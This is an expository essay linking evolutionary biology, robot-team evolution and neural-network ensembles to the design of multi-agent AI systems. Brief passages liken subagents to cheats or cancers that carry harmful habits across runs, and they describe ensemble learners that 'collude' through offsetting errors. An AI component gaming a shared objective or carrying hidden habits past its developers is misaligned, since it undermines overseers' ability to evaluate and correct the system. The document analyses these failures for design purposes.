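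Young jellyfish in the wild mostly pick up their algae from seawater, so it is puzzling that the algae are helpful. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm algae did and the algae's own fitness, which may limit how harmful they can become. Hosts may also favour helpful symbionts or punish costly ones. According to the models in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, horizontal transmission can then strengthen selection for helping, because helpful symbionts infect more hosts. Vertical transmission can even weaken this selection, since it leaves fewer uninfected hosts for them to infect. Similarly, when many developers can adopt a subagent for their own systems, reuse selects for usefulness if they can tell which subagents help, and otherwise for whatever gets a subagent adopted.

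An experiment with M13, a phage much like f1, also complicates the simple rule. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, grew infected bacteria in conditions where the phage made them grow faster. At each of 20 transfers, fresh uninfected bacteria made up 0%, about 1%, about 50% or 100% of the new culture, depending on the treatment. Infected bacteria from the 1% and 50% treatments, which allowed both vertical and horizontal transmission, ended up growing fastest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if horizontal transmission made the phage harmful. But when the researchers put the same phages into the original bacterial strain, the phages reduced its fitness. The phages may have become more harmful while the bacteria living with them adapted to the harm. If so, testing a part only alongside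 its current partners can hide the harm it does.

*Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* models a host and a pathogen that both evolve. In the model, a host gains more from getting rid of a pathogen that also infects its offspring, and the host's defences can cause the pathogen to evolve greater severity. If the host can't evolve, the model reproduces the older prediction that vertical transmission makes pathogens milder.

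Purely vertical transmission is also risky for the symbiont, which dies out if its hosts do. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports that almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread horizontally. Theory predicts that this mix of routes still favours milder parasites. *Mutualism in disguise* describes a mosquito parasite that spreads by both routes and promotes its host's egg production. In the M13 experiment, Shapiro and colleagues recovered no phage from 15 of the 18 cultures that received no fresh bacteria. Either the infection had died out or the phages had stopped making infectious particles, as f1 did.

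Even when symbionts share the fate of their host, they can compete with each other inside it. A strain that uses the host's resources sparingly leaves more for strains that don't. Frank's *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence* therefore predicts that the harm to a host depends on how closely related its parasites are. Parasites descended from a single founder would have little such competition.

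### Counting founders

How much a single founder helps follows from a short calculation. Suppose N unrelated founders start a group, contribute equally to it, and copy themselves without mutation. Pick two members at random. Whichever founder the first came from, the chance that the second came from the same one is 1/N. If it did, the two are identical and count as 1. If not, they are no more alike than strangers and count as 0. The average is the relatedness of the group:

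r = (1/N) × 1 + (1 − 1/N) × 0 = 1/N

Relatedness is 1 with one founder, 1/2 with two and 1/10 with ten. For N founders, Hamilton's rule, br > c, becomes b > Nc. With one founder, selection favours any act that benefits the others by more than it costs the actor, but with ten the benefit has to be more than ten times the cost. *Multicellularity in animals* points out that members of a clonal group have the same fitness interests, so selection can favour a cell that gives up its own reproduction entirely.

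Adding a second founder reduces a group's output more than adding any later one. In Frank's model of competition within groups, everyone's fitness settles at r, the relatedness within the group, so a group with two founders loses half of its potential output and a third removes only another sixth. In the worked example of cooperators and defectors, cooperation spreads if 5r is greater than 1, so it spreads in groups with four founders and only breaks even in groups with five.

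If the founders contribute unequally, relatedness is the sum of their squared shares. If one founder produces 90% of a group and another produces 10%, relatedness is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a founder that arrives late and contributes little lowers relatedness much less than an equal partner would. The simulations in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* use this to produce any relatedness between 0 and 1, by varying how long the first founder has a patch to itself before the others arrive.

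Offspring can pass through a one-cell bottleneck even if they have many cells when they leave their parent. Snowflake yeast grows as a branching cluster and reproduces when a branch breaks off. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* shows that all the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, so the new cluster has passed through the bottleneck.

### Cheats in amoebae and fungi

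The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. Around 10,000 cells then gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a fruiting body, a ball of spores on a stalk. The 20% of cells that form the stalk die, and the other 80% become spores. Since the cells come from the surrounding soil, they can belong to different strains. A strain can defect by putting more than its share of cells into the spores, and biologists call such a strain a cheat.

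Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) describes how Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues encouraged cheating. They started 24 lines from one clone. In every round they collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and put about a million on a new plate, so that a new mutant would usually be among cells without its mutation. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) gives the results after 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. Cells from 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the clones in a line (69% in one line) could no longer form fruiting bodies by themselves and could make spores only by exploiting others.

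Walker and colleagues tested whether losing the ability to fruit simply helped the amoebae to feed or grow. They ran a parallel experiment that kept the amoebae from reaching the multicellular stage, and clones that couldn't fruit hardly increased. They also sequenced the original lines and found mutations in 29 genes. Twenty-eight of these genes had a single variant each, but *grlG* had 15, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Variants in the first half of *grlG* were associated with the loss of fruiting.

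The experiment with the 24 lines included no high-relatedness lines for comparison. *Does high relatedness promote cheaterfree multicellularity* reports such a comparison in the same species, using artificial life cycles. Cheating mutants spread when relatedness was low, and high relatedness was enough to stop them.

Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also measured how quickly cheats arise. They grew 90 lines for almost a thousand generations each, repeatedly picking one amoeba at random to start the next plate, and never let them form fruiting bodies. None lost the ability to fruit in some 90,000 line-generations, so the rate of loss is probably below about one in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that the descendants of a single amoeba could divide for at least 100 generations before cheating became a serious problem, and that even a colony with as many cells as a blue whale would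 be safe. This fits what they find in the wild, where fruiting bodies consist of close kin or clones. Among more than 2,000 wild clones, they had found none that depended on cheating.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, controlled relatedness differently. The fungus *Neurospora crassa* grows as a network of filaments, and neighbouring networks can fuse and exchange nuclei. The researchers started eight lines from a strain that fuses freely and eight from a mutant that can't fuse. Every colony in both sets grew from a single-celled spore, but the spores were sown so densely that colonies in the fusing lines merged almost immediately into one. Nuclei from all the spores then competed within the merged colony to get into the next generation of spores.

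After 31 transfers, spore production had fallen by a factor of three on average in the fusing lines but had not changed significantly in the others. Every fusing line contained cheats that did badly when grown alone (one made about 1/64 as many spores as its ancestor), and most of these did well when mixed with the ancestor. They succeeded mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production rather than by increasing their own. Since the two treatments used different strains, Bastiaans and colleagues also tested three evolved types, two of them cheats, against a version of the ancestor they couldn't fuse with. The cheats no longer had a significant advantage. So a single-celled stage protects the group only if the descendants of different founders then stay apart.

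Preventing fusion didn't fully protect the lines. Three of the eight non-fusing lines also contained types with low spore production, which made up 53% of one line after ten more transfers. The researchers didn't measure whether these types had a competitive advantage, but suggest they might live off enzymes that neighbouring colonies leak. Cheats also didn't always take over when fusion was possible, as their share fell in six of the eight fusing lines and reached 100% in only one. In one line that the researchers examined closely, cheats had an advantage only when rare, as one would expect if common cheats run out of others to exploit.

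### Breeding groups through different life cycles

A bottleneck aligns the parts with the whole but doesn't guarantee that the whole will evolve abilities of its own. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form mats on the surface of a liquid. Mat-forming cells produce a glue that holds them together. Making the glue burdens each cell, but the mat gives all of them access to oxygen. Mutants known as smooth cells stop making the glue but still get the oxygen, and they eventually cause the mat to collapse.

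The researchers bred mats through two life cycles. In the cheat-purging cycle, only mat-forming cells from an old mat could start a new one. In the cheat-embracing cycle, only smooth cells could leave the old mat, and their descendants had to evolve back into mat-formers within three days. In both, a single colony of mat-forming cells founded each new mat, so both had the bottleneck. Each cycle was tested on 15 populations of eight lines. When a line failed to complete its cycle, a copy of a surviving line from the same population replaced it.

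After ten generations, lines in both treatments had become better at leaving new mats. In the purging treatment, the cells had improved similarly, measured by how many a mat contained, and this explains why the lines improved. In the embracing treatment, lines improved while the number of cells per mat fell. Instead, each type of cell had become more reliable at giving rise to the other in time for the next stage. The fittest line had acquired a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA repair gene caused a run of seven identical letters in another gene to often gain or lose a letter, which turned mat formation off and on. When the researchers restored the repair gene, the line switched much less well.

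Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted this as the fitness of groups becoming "decoupled" from that of cells. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, reject this description in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022). They argue that the fitness of cells and of groups must agree when both are calculated over the same period, so the drop in the experiment was in short-term performance. A cell lineage that produces fewer cells this week but reliably founds the next mat does better in the long run. The experiment still shows that the life cycle matters. Purging the cheats kept cells and groups aligned, but the groups gained little beyond better cells.

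### Germ line, body cells and cancer

The smooth cells in the embracing treatment acted as a simple germ line, the cells from which the next generation comes. A body's other cells are its soma, which can help the germ line but leaves no descendants of its own once the body dies. Many animals set their germ line aside early in development, so a mutation in a skin cell can't reach the next generation, however fast the cell divides. Fungi like *Neurospora* have no such barrier, because any fragment of the network can produce spores and nuclei can move through much of it.

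Separating the germ line early may matter more for building complex bodies than a one-cell bottleneck. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared many species and found no significant relationship between a strict one-cell bottleneck and either the number of cells or the number of cell types. However, lineages with such a bottleneck tended to separate their germ line early. The study suggests that bottlenecks might contribute indirectly by making this early separation possible, which then suppresses conflict enough for specialised cells to evolve.

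Neither arrangement stops selection inside a body during its lifetime. Mutations arise as cells divide, and a human body contains tens of trillions of cells. If a mutation makes a cell divide when it should stop, or survive when it should die, that cell leaves more copies than its neighbours. Cancer is the best-known result of this within-group selection. Further mutations can make the cell's descendants grow faster or evade the immune system, and the tumour can eventually kill the body it depends on.

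A tumour normally dies with its host, and everything its cells evolved is lost, so the next person's cancer has to start again from ordinary cells. Genes that suppress cancer, by contrast, pass through the germ line and can improve over many generations. This difference helps to explain how large, long-lived animals can exist, but it depends on cancer cells being unable to leave the body. A few cancers can spread to new hosts (horizontal transmission), so they survive the death of any one host. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial tumour by biting each other, and a venereal tumour of dogs has spread from animal to animal for thousands of years.

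A subagent that keeps learning during a long task could go wrong in a similar way. If the developer starts every run from the original weights, any harmful habit the subagent picks up disappears when the run ends. Saving the altered weights for the next run, or letting subagents write to a memory that later runs read, can carry the habit over. Frozen subagents, like those the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model, can't acquire such a habit in their weights.

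### What a single founder costs

If the founding cell carries a harmful mutation, every cell in the body inherits it. For the 90 amoeba lines, the researchers picked each founder at random, with no competition, so all but the most severe mutations became permanent. A bottleneck therefore needs selection between wholes to remove those that had a bad founder. In the worked example, too, the bottleneck raised the share of cooperators only through selection between groups.

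Another drawback is lost diversity. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium* and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. After ten rounds of fruiting, one strain prevailed in every high-relatedness population, while three predominated in every low-relatedness one. They concluded that cheating didn't explain the difference. Such variety can help if conditions change or a task benefits from members with different strengths. A team of subagents copied from one model would start with the same blind spots.

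### Joining unlike partners

The biologist David Queller divided the major transitions in evolution into fraternal ones, which join relatives, and egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives many-celled bodies and insect colonies as examples of fraternal transitions. The standard egalitarian example is the complex cell. It began when one microbe engulfed another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy.

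Partners of different kinds join because each does something the other can't, so they can't rely on a common founder. Each new whole needs at least one founder of each kind, and the two are unrelated, so relatedness doesn't favor either one making sacrifices for the other. *Evolutionary Connectionism* says that relatives need to evolve traits that limit mixing, such as a small number of founders or a separate germ line, while unlike partners need to evolve a way of being passed on together, typically through a shift from horizontal to vertical transmission. A team of different AI models is closer to the egalitarian case, that of unlike partners, so starting every member from the same weights isn't an option.

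Each kind of partner can still have its own bottleneck. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mother, which keeps the mitochondria within a cell similar and reduces competition among them.

Even rivals can evolve to cooperate when they share a fate. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes an experiment in which Joel Sachs and James Bull made f1 and another phage, IKe, depend on sharing the same bacteria. At first, each did worse when the other was present. After 50 rounds, f1 was producing 50 times more copies of itself and IKe 1,000 times more, and the researchers often found both genomes packed into a single shell.

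Shared fate aligns parts with the whole only if wholes differ from one another. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes a computer model of primitive cells containing self-copying molecules, some useful to the cell and some parasitic. When the molecules copied themselves many times per cell division, parasites multiplied and used up the cell's resources, and cells with no self-copying molecules outcompeted the others. When the molecules copied themselves once per division, cells with useful molecules won and eventually contained no parasites, but only if dividing cells split their molecules at random, so that some daughter cells happened to receive no parasites. When every division was even, the parasites took over and the cells carrying them died out.

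## Robot teams evolved by individual score or by team score

Engineers who evolve robots can set relatedness and the level of selection separately, which is rarely possible with animals. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) varied both in simulated teams of ten robots. Team members were either clones or genetically different, and parents were chosen by either their own score or their team's. Most earlier projects in the paper's survey had combined clones with team selection, usually without discussing the level of selection.

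### Four algorithms and three tasks

The simulation modelled real robots about the size of a sugar cube, with two wheels, five infrared sensors and a simple camera. A neural network with three hidden neurons turned the sensor readings into wheel speeds. Its 32 connection weights made up the robot's genome and started at random values.

Each population had 100 teams. In every generation a team had ten three-minute trials in a small arena, where robots scored by pushing tokens to a white wall. A robot or team with twice the score was twice as likely to become a parent, and mutation and occasional recombination supplied new variation. The four algorithms built new teams differently:

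- Clones, individual selection: draw two robots by their own scores, make one new genome from them, and fill a team with ten copies of it.
- Clones, team selection: do the same, but draw two teams by their total scores.
- Mixed teams, individual selection: draw two robots by their own scores for each new robot, so that a team of ten comes from ten separate draws.
- Mixed teams, team selection: draw two teams by their total scores for each new robot, and pick one parent at random from each.

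A clone team passes through a genetic bottleneck because all its robots are copied from one genome. Robots in a mixed team are, on average, no more alike genetically than robots from different teams.

The three tasks differed in who got the points. The first used six small tokens, each of which a robot could push alone for 1 point. The second used four large tokens, each of which took at least two robots to push. Each large token earned 1 point for every one of the ten team members, including any that had done nothing. The third task combined six small tokens and four large ones under the same rules. In that task, a robot that helped with a large token earned no more from it than a teammate that was collecting small ones, so helping put it behind its teammates in points.

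Waibel and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times on each task for 300 generations, then tested the best team from every run 1,000 more times.

| Method | Small tokens | Large tokens | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, individual selection | Middle | Best (tied) | Best (tied) |
| Clones, team selection | Middle | Best (tied) | Best (tied) |
| Mixed teams, individual selection | Best | Worse | Worse; favoured small tokens |
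| Mixed teams, team selection | Worst | Worse | Worse; favoured large tokens |

### Why team selection gave a weak signal

When there were only small tokens to collect, mixed teams under individual selection beat both kinds of clone team (P < 0.001 and P < 0.006). Individual and team interests did not conflict, since a robot that collected more tokens raised both its own score and its team's. Mixed teams also benefited from a larger number of different genomes, with 1,000 per generation compared with 100 in a clone population. When the researchers equalised the number of genomes and the trials per genome, mixed teams lost their advantage.

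Mixed teams under team selection did worst on this task, with or without that correction. The Price equation shows why. Suppose skill at collecting tokens varies across the robot population with variance V, and a team's score is the sum of its members' skills. Under individual selection, average skill rises each generation by V divided by the current average. Team selection gives all ten members of a team the same chance of becoming parents, so the within-group term is zero and any progress has to come from differences between teams. The average skill of ten robots picked at random has a variance of only V/10, because good and bad members mostly cancel out, so skill improves a tenth as fast as under individual selection.

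A robot's own skill explains 10% of the variation in the score that determines whether it reproduces, and its nine teammates explain the rest. Giving each team ten trials doesn't reduce the teammates' share, because they are the same in every trial.

Clones avoid the problem because all the variation lies between teams, so team selection acts on the full V. Individual selection is also harmless, because a clone that outscores a teammate by luck passes on the same genome the teammate would have. The ten clones' chances of being selected add up to their team's chance, so the two clone algorithms are equivalent. Their results didn't differ significantly on any task (P = 0.337, 0.839 and 0.310).

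That equivalence depends on drawing parents in proportion to score. If only the top scorers reproduce, individual selection could favour a genome whose copies include a few high scorers and many low scorers. Waibel and colleagues tried keeping the top 30% and again found no significant difference.

### Large tokens, and a real conflict

On the task with only large tokens, teams of clones outscored mixed teams in every comparison (P < 0.001), by up to 70% for the best teams. Every member of a team got the same points, so individual selection could not favor one teammate over another and gave the same weak signal as team selection.

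The researchers then gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, instead of 1 point to all ten members, and equalised the number of genomes. Individual selection now worked better than team selection in mixed teams (P < 0.001), but clones still did best. Waibel and colleagues suggest that clones did best because each has to coordinate only with copies of itself, while a robot in a mixed team has nine different partners, which change every generation. If so, the remaining gap between mixed teams and clones is a coordination problem, and no robot is gaining at its team's expense.

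Only the third task put individual score in conflict with team score. A large token is worth 10 points to the team, or 5 per carrier, and each carrier gets back half a point of its 5. If fetching either kind of token takes equally long, the carrier gives up the 1 point it could have earned from a small token. These payoffs match those in the worked example of cooperators and defectors, where cooperation spreads only if relatedness (counting the actor as part of its own group) is above 0.2. Relatedness averages about 0.1 in random teams of ten and is 1 in teams of clones. The match is only rough, because a robot that pushes a large token alone achieves nothing.

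As this predicts, mixed teams under individual selection collected a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, and the other three kinds of team did the opposite (all P < 0.001). Yet mixed teams had similar total scores under both kinds of selection (P = 0.490). Team selection rewarded the right behaviour but did so less efficiently than individual selection, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. These failures need different remedies, but a developer who looked only at team scores couldn't have told them apart.

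A further experiment showed that the robots' preference for large or small tokens depended on how the points for large tokens were shared. For 300 generations, mixed teams under individual selection played the third task with 5 points going to each carrier of a large token, and they came to favour large tokens. The researchers then gave 1 point to every team member instead. A large token was still worth 10 points to the team, but by generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens and team scores had fallen (both P < 0.001). Some robots kept moving large tokens, apparently because their simple networks couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds.

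Waibel and colleagues recommend mixed teams with individual selection for tasks that need no cooperation, and teams of clones for tasks that do. They call clones a safe choice when it is hard to judge how much cooperation a task needs, as long as specialisation brings no benefit. They suggest using many clone teams to make up for testing fewer genomes. They advise against team selection of mixed teams for any of the three kinds of task.

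*Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots* describes a similar comparison using robots that could signal the location of food or poison with coloured light. Signalling helped the group but disadvantaged the signaller. It evolved when the robots were related or selected as teams, but not when unrelated robots were selected individually. The same research group later chose related controllers and team selection for simulated flying robots that had to form a radio network for rescue workers. The score was the amount of data that got through, so nobody could work out what each robot had contributed.

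### Testing Hamilton's rule

The 2009 study compared only the extremes of relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested intermediate levels. They used groups of eight robots and gave the neural network a third output, which determined whether a robot kept the reward of c for each food item or gave it up. When a robot gave up the reward, the other seven shared a reward of b.

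The researchers controlled relatedness by mixing clones. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, a robot and a randomly chosen groupmate are identical with probability 42/56, so relatedness is about 0.75. Other mixtures gave values near 0.5 and 0.25. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and evolved 20 populations for each combination, always selecting individuals.

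After 500 generations, sharing had spread in every combination where r was above c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and robots shared little where r was below c/b. Where the two were equal, the average proportion of items given away stayed close to its starting value of one half, and populations varied much more, as expected if only chance is at work.

The test was demanding in that simple derivations of the rule assume mutations have small effects, but over 40% of moderate mutations in the two treatments examined changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. It was also easy in one way, because b and c were fixed by design and didn't depend on how many other robots shared. It therefore doesn't settle the objection about tasks with thresholds, such as moving a token that needs two robots.

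*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same contrast for pairs of robots without memory. Helping became common when each robot's partner was its clone. With random partners, helping fell below the rate expected by chance, so the robots were actively avoiding it. Floreano and Keller point out that robots able to recognise each other and remember past encounters might also evolve reciprocal sharing or reputations. Language-model agents can recognise and remember each other, so results from these simple controllers may underestimate how well unrelated agents can cooperate.

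### Clones selected alone

Selecting clones by individual score is safe only if the clones earn their scores together. In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024) evolved a simulated agent alone to find and stay near patches of pheromone, a chemical signal. Every ten generations, they put 1,024 copies of the best agent in one arena, where the only pheromone came from the agents themselves. The group's score did not affect selection.

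In the run that Takata and colleagues describe in most detail, the group did best around generation 500, when the agents gathered in stationary clusters. Its score then fell to about the level of generation 100, although the agent still did well alone. They suggest that the network was drifting randomly in ways that made no difference to a solitary agent. They write in their abstract that over-optimising individuals "almost always" makes groups less effective, but this seems too strong, because across ten runs the scores of groups whose agents did well individually varied widely.

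Competition within the group can't explain the decline, since the agents were identical and had no groupmates during selection. The Dekalb hens, selected in single cages, are a closer parallel. A developer who tunes a single model in isolation and then deploys a thousand copies to work together risks the same decline.

### Teams that need different roles

None of the tasks in the 2009 study rewarded specialisation, so its case for clones doesn't extend to teams whose members need different abilities. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out when such differences help. In their model, agents divide their effort among several tasks. One formula turns the efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the scores into a team reward.

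Suppose two robots have one unit of effort each and there are two goals. A goal's score is the largest effort any one robot puts into it, and the team receives the lower of the two scores. If each robot takes a different goal, the team gets 1. If both must divide their effort in the same way, the best they can do is put half into each goal, and the team gets 0.5. But if a goal's score is the average effort put into it, identical robots do as well as different ones.

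Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this. Different roles can't raise the reward if spreading a given effort evenly across agents is always at least as good for a task as concentrating it. Different roles do help if concentrating effort is strictly better and every task counts towards the reward, unless the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into a single task.

Different roles don't necessarily require different genomes or networks. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical networks sense each other better, the agents learned to divide up the work, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Similarly, cells in a body specialise despite sharing a genome.

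When team members need to differ genetically, engineers often use cooperative coevolution, which keeps a separate population for each role and builds teams by taking one member from each. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) explains that trying each candidate in several random teams makes a bad one less likely to score well because of good partners. In a team of ten, if the team's score is the sum of its members' skills and skill varies equally in every role, a candidate's own skill explains k/(k + 9) of the variation in its average score over k teams. This is 10% with one team, 50% with nine and 90% with 81.

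A cheaper way to strengthen the signal is to estimate what the team would have scored without the candidate. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, did this for boats that rescue simulated swimmers, and ran the evolved controllers on up to eight real boats. Each boat had its own population of 50 neural networks. Selection used both the team's score, G, which counts the swimmers rescued, and each boat's difference score:

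D = G − (G recalculated with this boat's path removed)

A boat gets credit for reaching a swimmer if no other boat does. If two boats reach the same swimmer, neither gets credit, because the other would have made the rescue anyway. As long as the other boats' paths stay the same, a boat can raise D only by raising G, which rules out defection.

In practice, boats react to each other, so one can raise its own score while lowering the team's. Suppose one boat blocks another from reaching two swimmers and then rescues one of them. The team loses a rescue, but the first boat gains a point because the calculation leaves the blocked boat's path as it was. Selecting on the team's score as well should make such behaviour less advantageous.

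*SwarmCoDe* (Wilhelm and Hughes, 2026) lets the number of roles evolve too. Its simulated robots collect packages that require different tools and robot sizes. The algorithm groups similar designs into "species", which compete for places in the next generation, while designs within a species compete to reproduce. Each design receives its team's score, cut to a quarter if the team does at least as well without it. The number of species matched the number of roles in tasks with one and two roles, and averaged 4.8 in a task with four. Performance fell when the researchers removed the penalty for designs that didn't contribute, and fell further when they replaced the evolved choice of partner species with random partnering.

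Scoring a team with and without one member works less well in large teams. Wilhelm and Hughes dropped this test in a comparison that used twenty separate populations, each supplying one robot, because removing a single robot barely changed the team's score.

Another option is to select whole teams and breed new ones by swapping complete members between them. Wischmann, Keller and Floreano (2013), in *Evolving team compositions by agent swapping*, found that swapping only members in corresponding positions made evolution converge too early on poor teams, while unrestricted swapping kept it from converging enough. Starting with unrestricted swaps and then restricting them worked much better than either method alone.

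### Roles under selection at two levels

In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) allow individual selection to continue inside groups but limit what it can change. Their simulated agents live in groups of up to 50. An agent can gain resources by "grazing", which requires moving more slowly than the group's average, or by touching a richer agent and receiving some of its resources. If every agent stopped moving, none could graze, because none would be slower than average. Agents that stay well supplied reproduce, and those that run out die.

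All agents in a group share a basic controller and a mutation operator, a small network that determines how offspring differ from their parents. Selection between groups shapes both. Only the connections among an agent's hidden neurons vary within a group, so individual selection can act only on those. Each new run starts with random connections, so the effects of individual selection within a group are lost when the run ends, much as a tumour's adaptations usually die with its host.

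The group's score counted grazing, energy costs and the ages of its surviving members, but not exchanges, which only move resources around. Exchanges still increased over 2,000 generations. In long test runs, some agents lived mainly by grazing and others mainly by exchange. Individuals switched between the two, but the proportions stayed roughly stable.

The group's net intake depended mostly on the shared controller. Replacing the evolved mutation operator with random noise reduced intake only slightly, and only until performance levelled off. When the controller was random too, intake stayed near zero. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that selection at two levels can help groups avoid exhausting a common resource, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because a random controller may fail simply because it can't do the task. A better test would be to evolve the shared controller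 for individual success and check whether the agents then ruin the group.

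## Ensembles and subagents trained on a single loss

Selection on team score improved mixed robot teams slowly because each robot's skill had so little effect on the score. Neural networks can avoid this problem. Training a network involves calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is). If several networks produce one output together, the gradient of their joint loss covers every weight in every network. A developer can then score only the whole and still know how to improve each part. This might be expected to remove conflict between the components and the whole, since no component has its own score.

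### Independent and joint training

An ensemble combines several models, usually by averaging their predictions. In a deep ensemble, the models are neural networks that start from different random weights. They make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out. Developers normally train the networks independently, with each minimising its own loss, and average the predictions afterwards. In joint training, they instead train all the networks together to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction. Joint training seems more sensible because users see only the average.

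In practice, training an ensemble's networks jointly usually gives worse results than training them independently. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared the two methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using eight network designs. Independent training gave higher accuracy with all eight. Five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.10% of test images correctly after independent training and 62.74% after joint training. The corresponding figures were 70.62% and 60.81% for three DenseNets, and 56.25% and 42.69% for five SqueezeNets. The smallest gap was 4.2 percentage points, for three ResNet-34 networks.

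Other researchers had seen this failure before, and one group attributed it to every member receiving an identical gradient. That happens only if the ensemble averages its members' raw scores before converting them into probabilities. The ImageNet ensembles averaged probabilities, so their members could receive different gradients, but joint training still performed worse.

### Loss minus diversity

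The explanation that Jeffares and colleagues propose starts from a short piece of algebra, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. Suppose the members of an ensemble make predictions f₁, f₂ and so on for a target y, and write f̄ for the average prediction. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the target:

f_j − y = (f_j − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

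Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. This leaves

average of (f_j − y)² = average of (f_j − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

or, rearranged,

ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. Jeffares and colleagues extend the definition to other losses by defining diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. They prove that, for any twice-differentiable loss, this difference is a weighted measure of the members' spread around the ensemble's prediction.

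Independent training minimises only the average member loss. Joint training minimises the whole right-hand side, so larger individual errors do no harm if diversity rises by the same amount. Take two learners and a target of 0:

| Predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 and −5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| +6 and −3 | 22.5 | 20.25 | 2.25 |

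The second pair has the same joint loss as the first. The gradient is also zero, so training does not move the learners back towards the target. On new data, however, the large errors may no longer cancel. If the learners now predict +6 and −3, the ensemble's error is 2.25. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The members shift their predictions in opposite directions that cancel in the average, so they look diverse although they have learned nothing different.

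### Testing for collusion

To see when collusion appears, the researchers trained ensembles on a mixture of the two objectives:

average member loss − β × diversity

Setting β to 0 trains the members independently, and setting it to 1 trains them jointly. Training fails when β is above 1, because members can lower the loss without limit by moving apart. With β at 1.1, the pair at +5 and −5 has a loss of −2.5, and a pair at +50 and −50 has a loss of −250.

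They trained small networks on four regression datasets and looked for three signs of collusion. The first, excessive diversity, stayed low for most values of β and then rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.

Next, they subtracted from each learner's predictions its average offset from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged. If the learners had learned different patterns in the data, most of their diversity should have remained. Under joint training, about half of it disappeared. In the example above, all of the diversity would disappear if the learners always predicted +5 and −5.

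The last sign was that learners depended on their partners. The researchers removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the learners at random and measured how much the ensemble's error rose. It rose sharply in jointly trained ensembles, where a learner that is wrong by +5 may depend on a partner that is wrong by −5 to cancel its error. For most other values of β, the removals had little effect.

Jeffares and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, a reason why diversity rises so late and so suddenly. For squared error, training on the mixed objective is equivalent to training each learner separately on a target shifted to compensate for the ensemble's current error. The shift is α times that error, where β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². It equals the ensemble's error at β = 0.75, is nine times that error at β = 0.99, and grows without limit as β approaches 1.

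These tests are good evidence that collusion happens in regression, but it doesn't always do damage. On a dataset of Facebook posts, diversity grew enormously and the test error hardly changed, apparently because a single feature carried nearly all the useful information and real diversity had little to add. The evidence for image classification is less direct. Joint training produced a larger gap between training loss and test loss on the CIFAR image datasets, and the individual members of jointly trained ensembles did badly on ImageNet. Collusion would explain both results, but other explanations are possible.

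### A joint loss that worked

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the collusion explanation. They trained networks to identify speech sounds, words and digits from brain activity recorded outside the skull. Single recordings are very noisy, so decoders combine many recordings of the same stimulus. They passed each recording through the same network, averaged the raw scores and trained on the loss of the average. This beat five other methods in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings per speech sound, it reached a balanced accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 11.3% when a network was trained on single recordings and its predictions were averaged only after training. In the seventh setting, imagined digits, it did worse than that alternative (41.8% against 52.6%).

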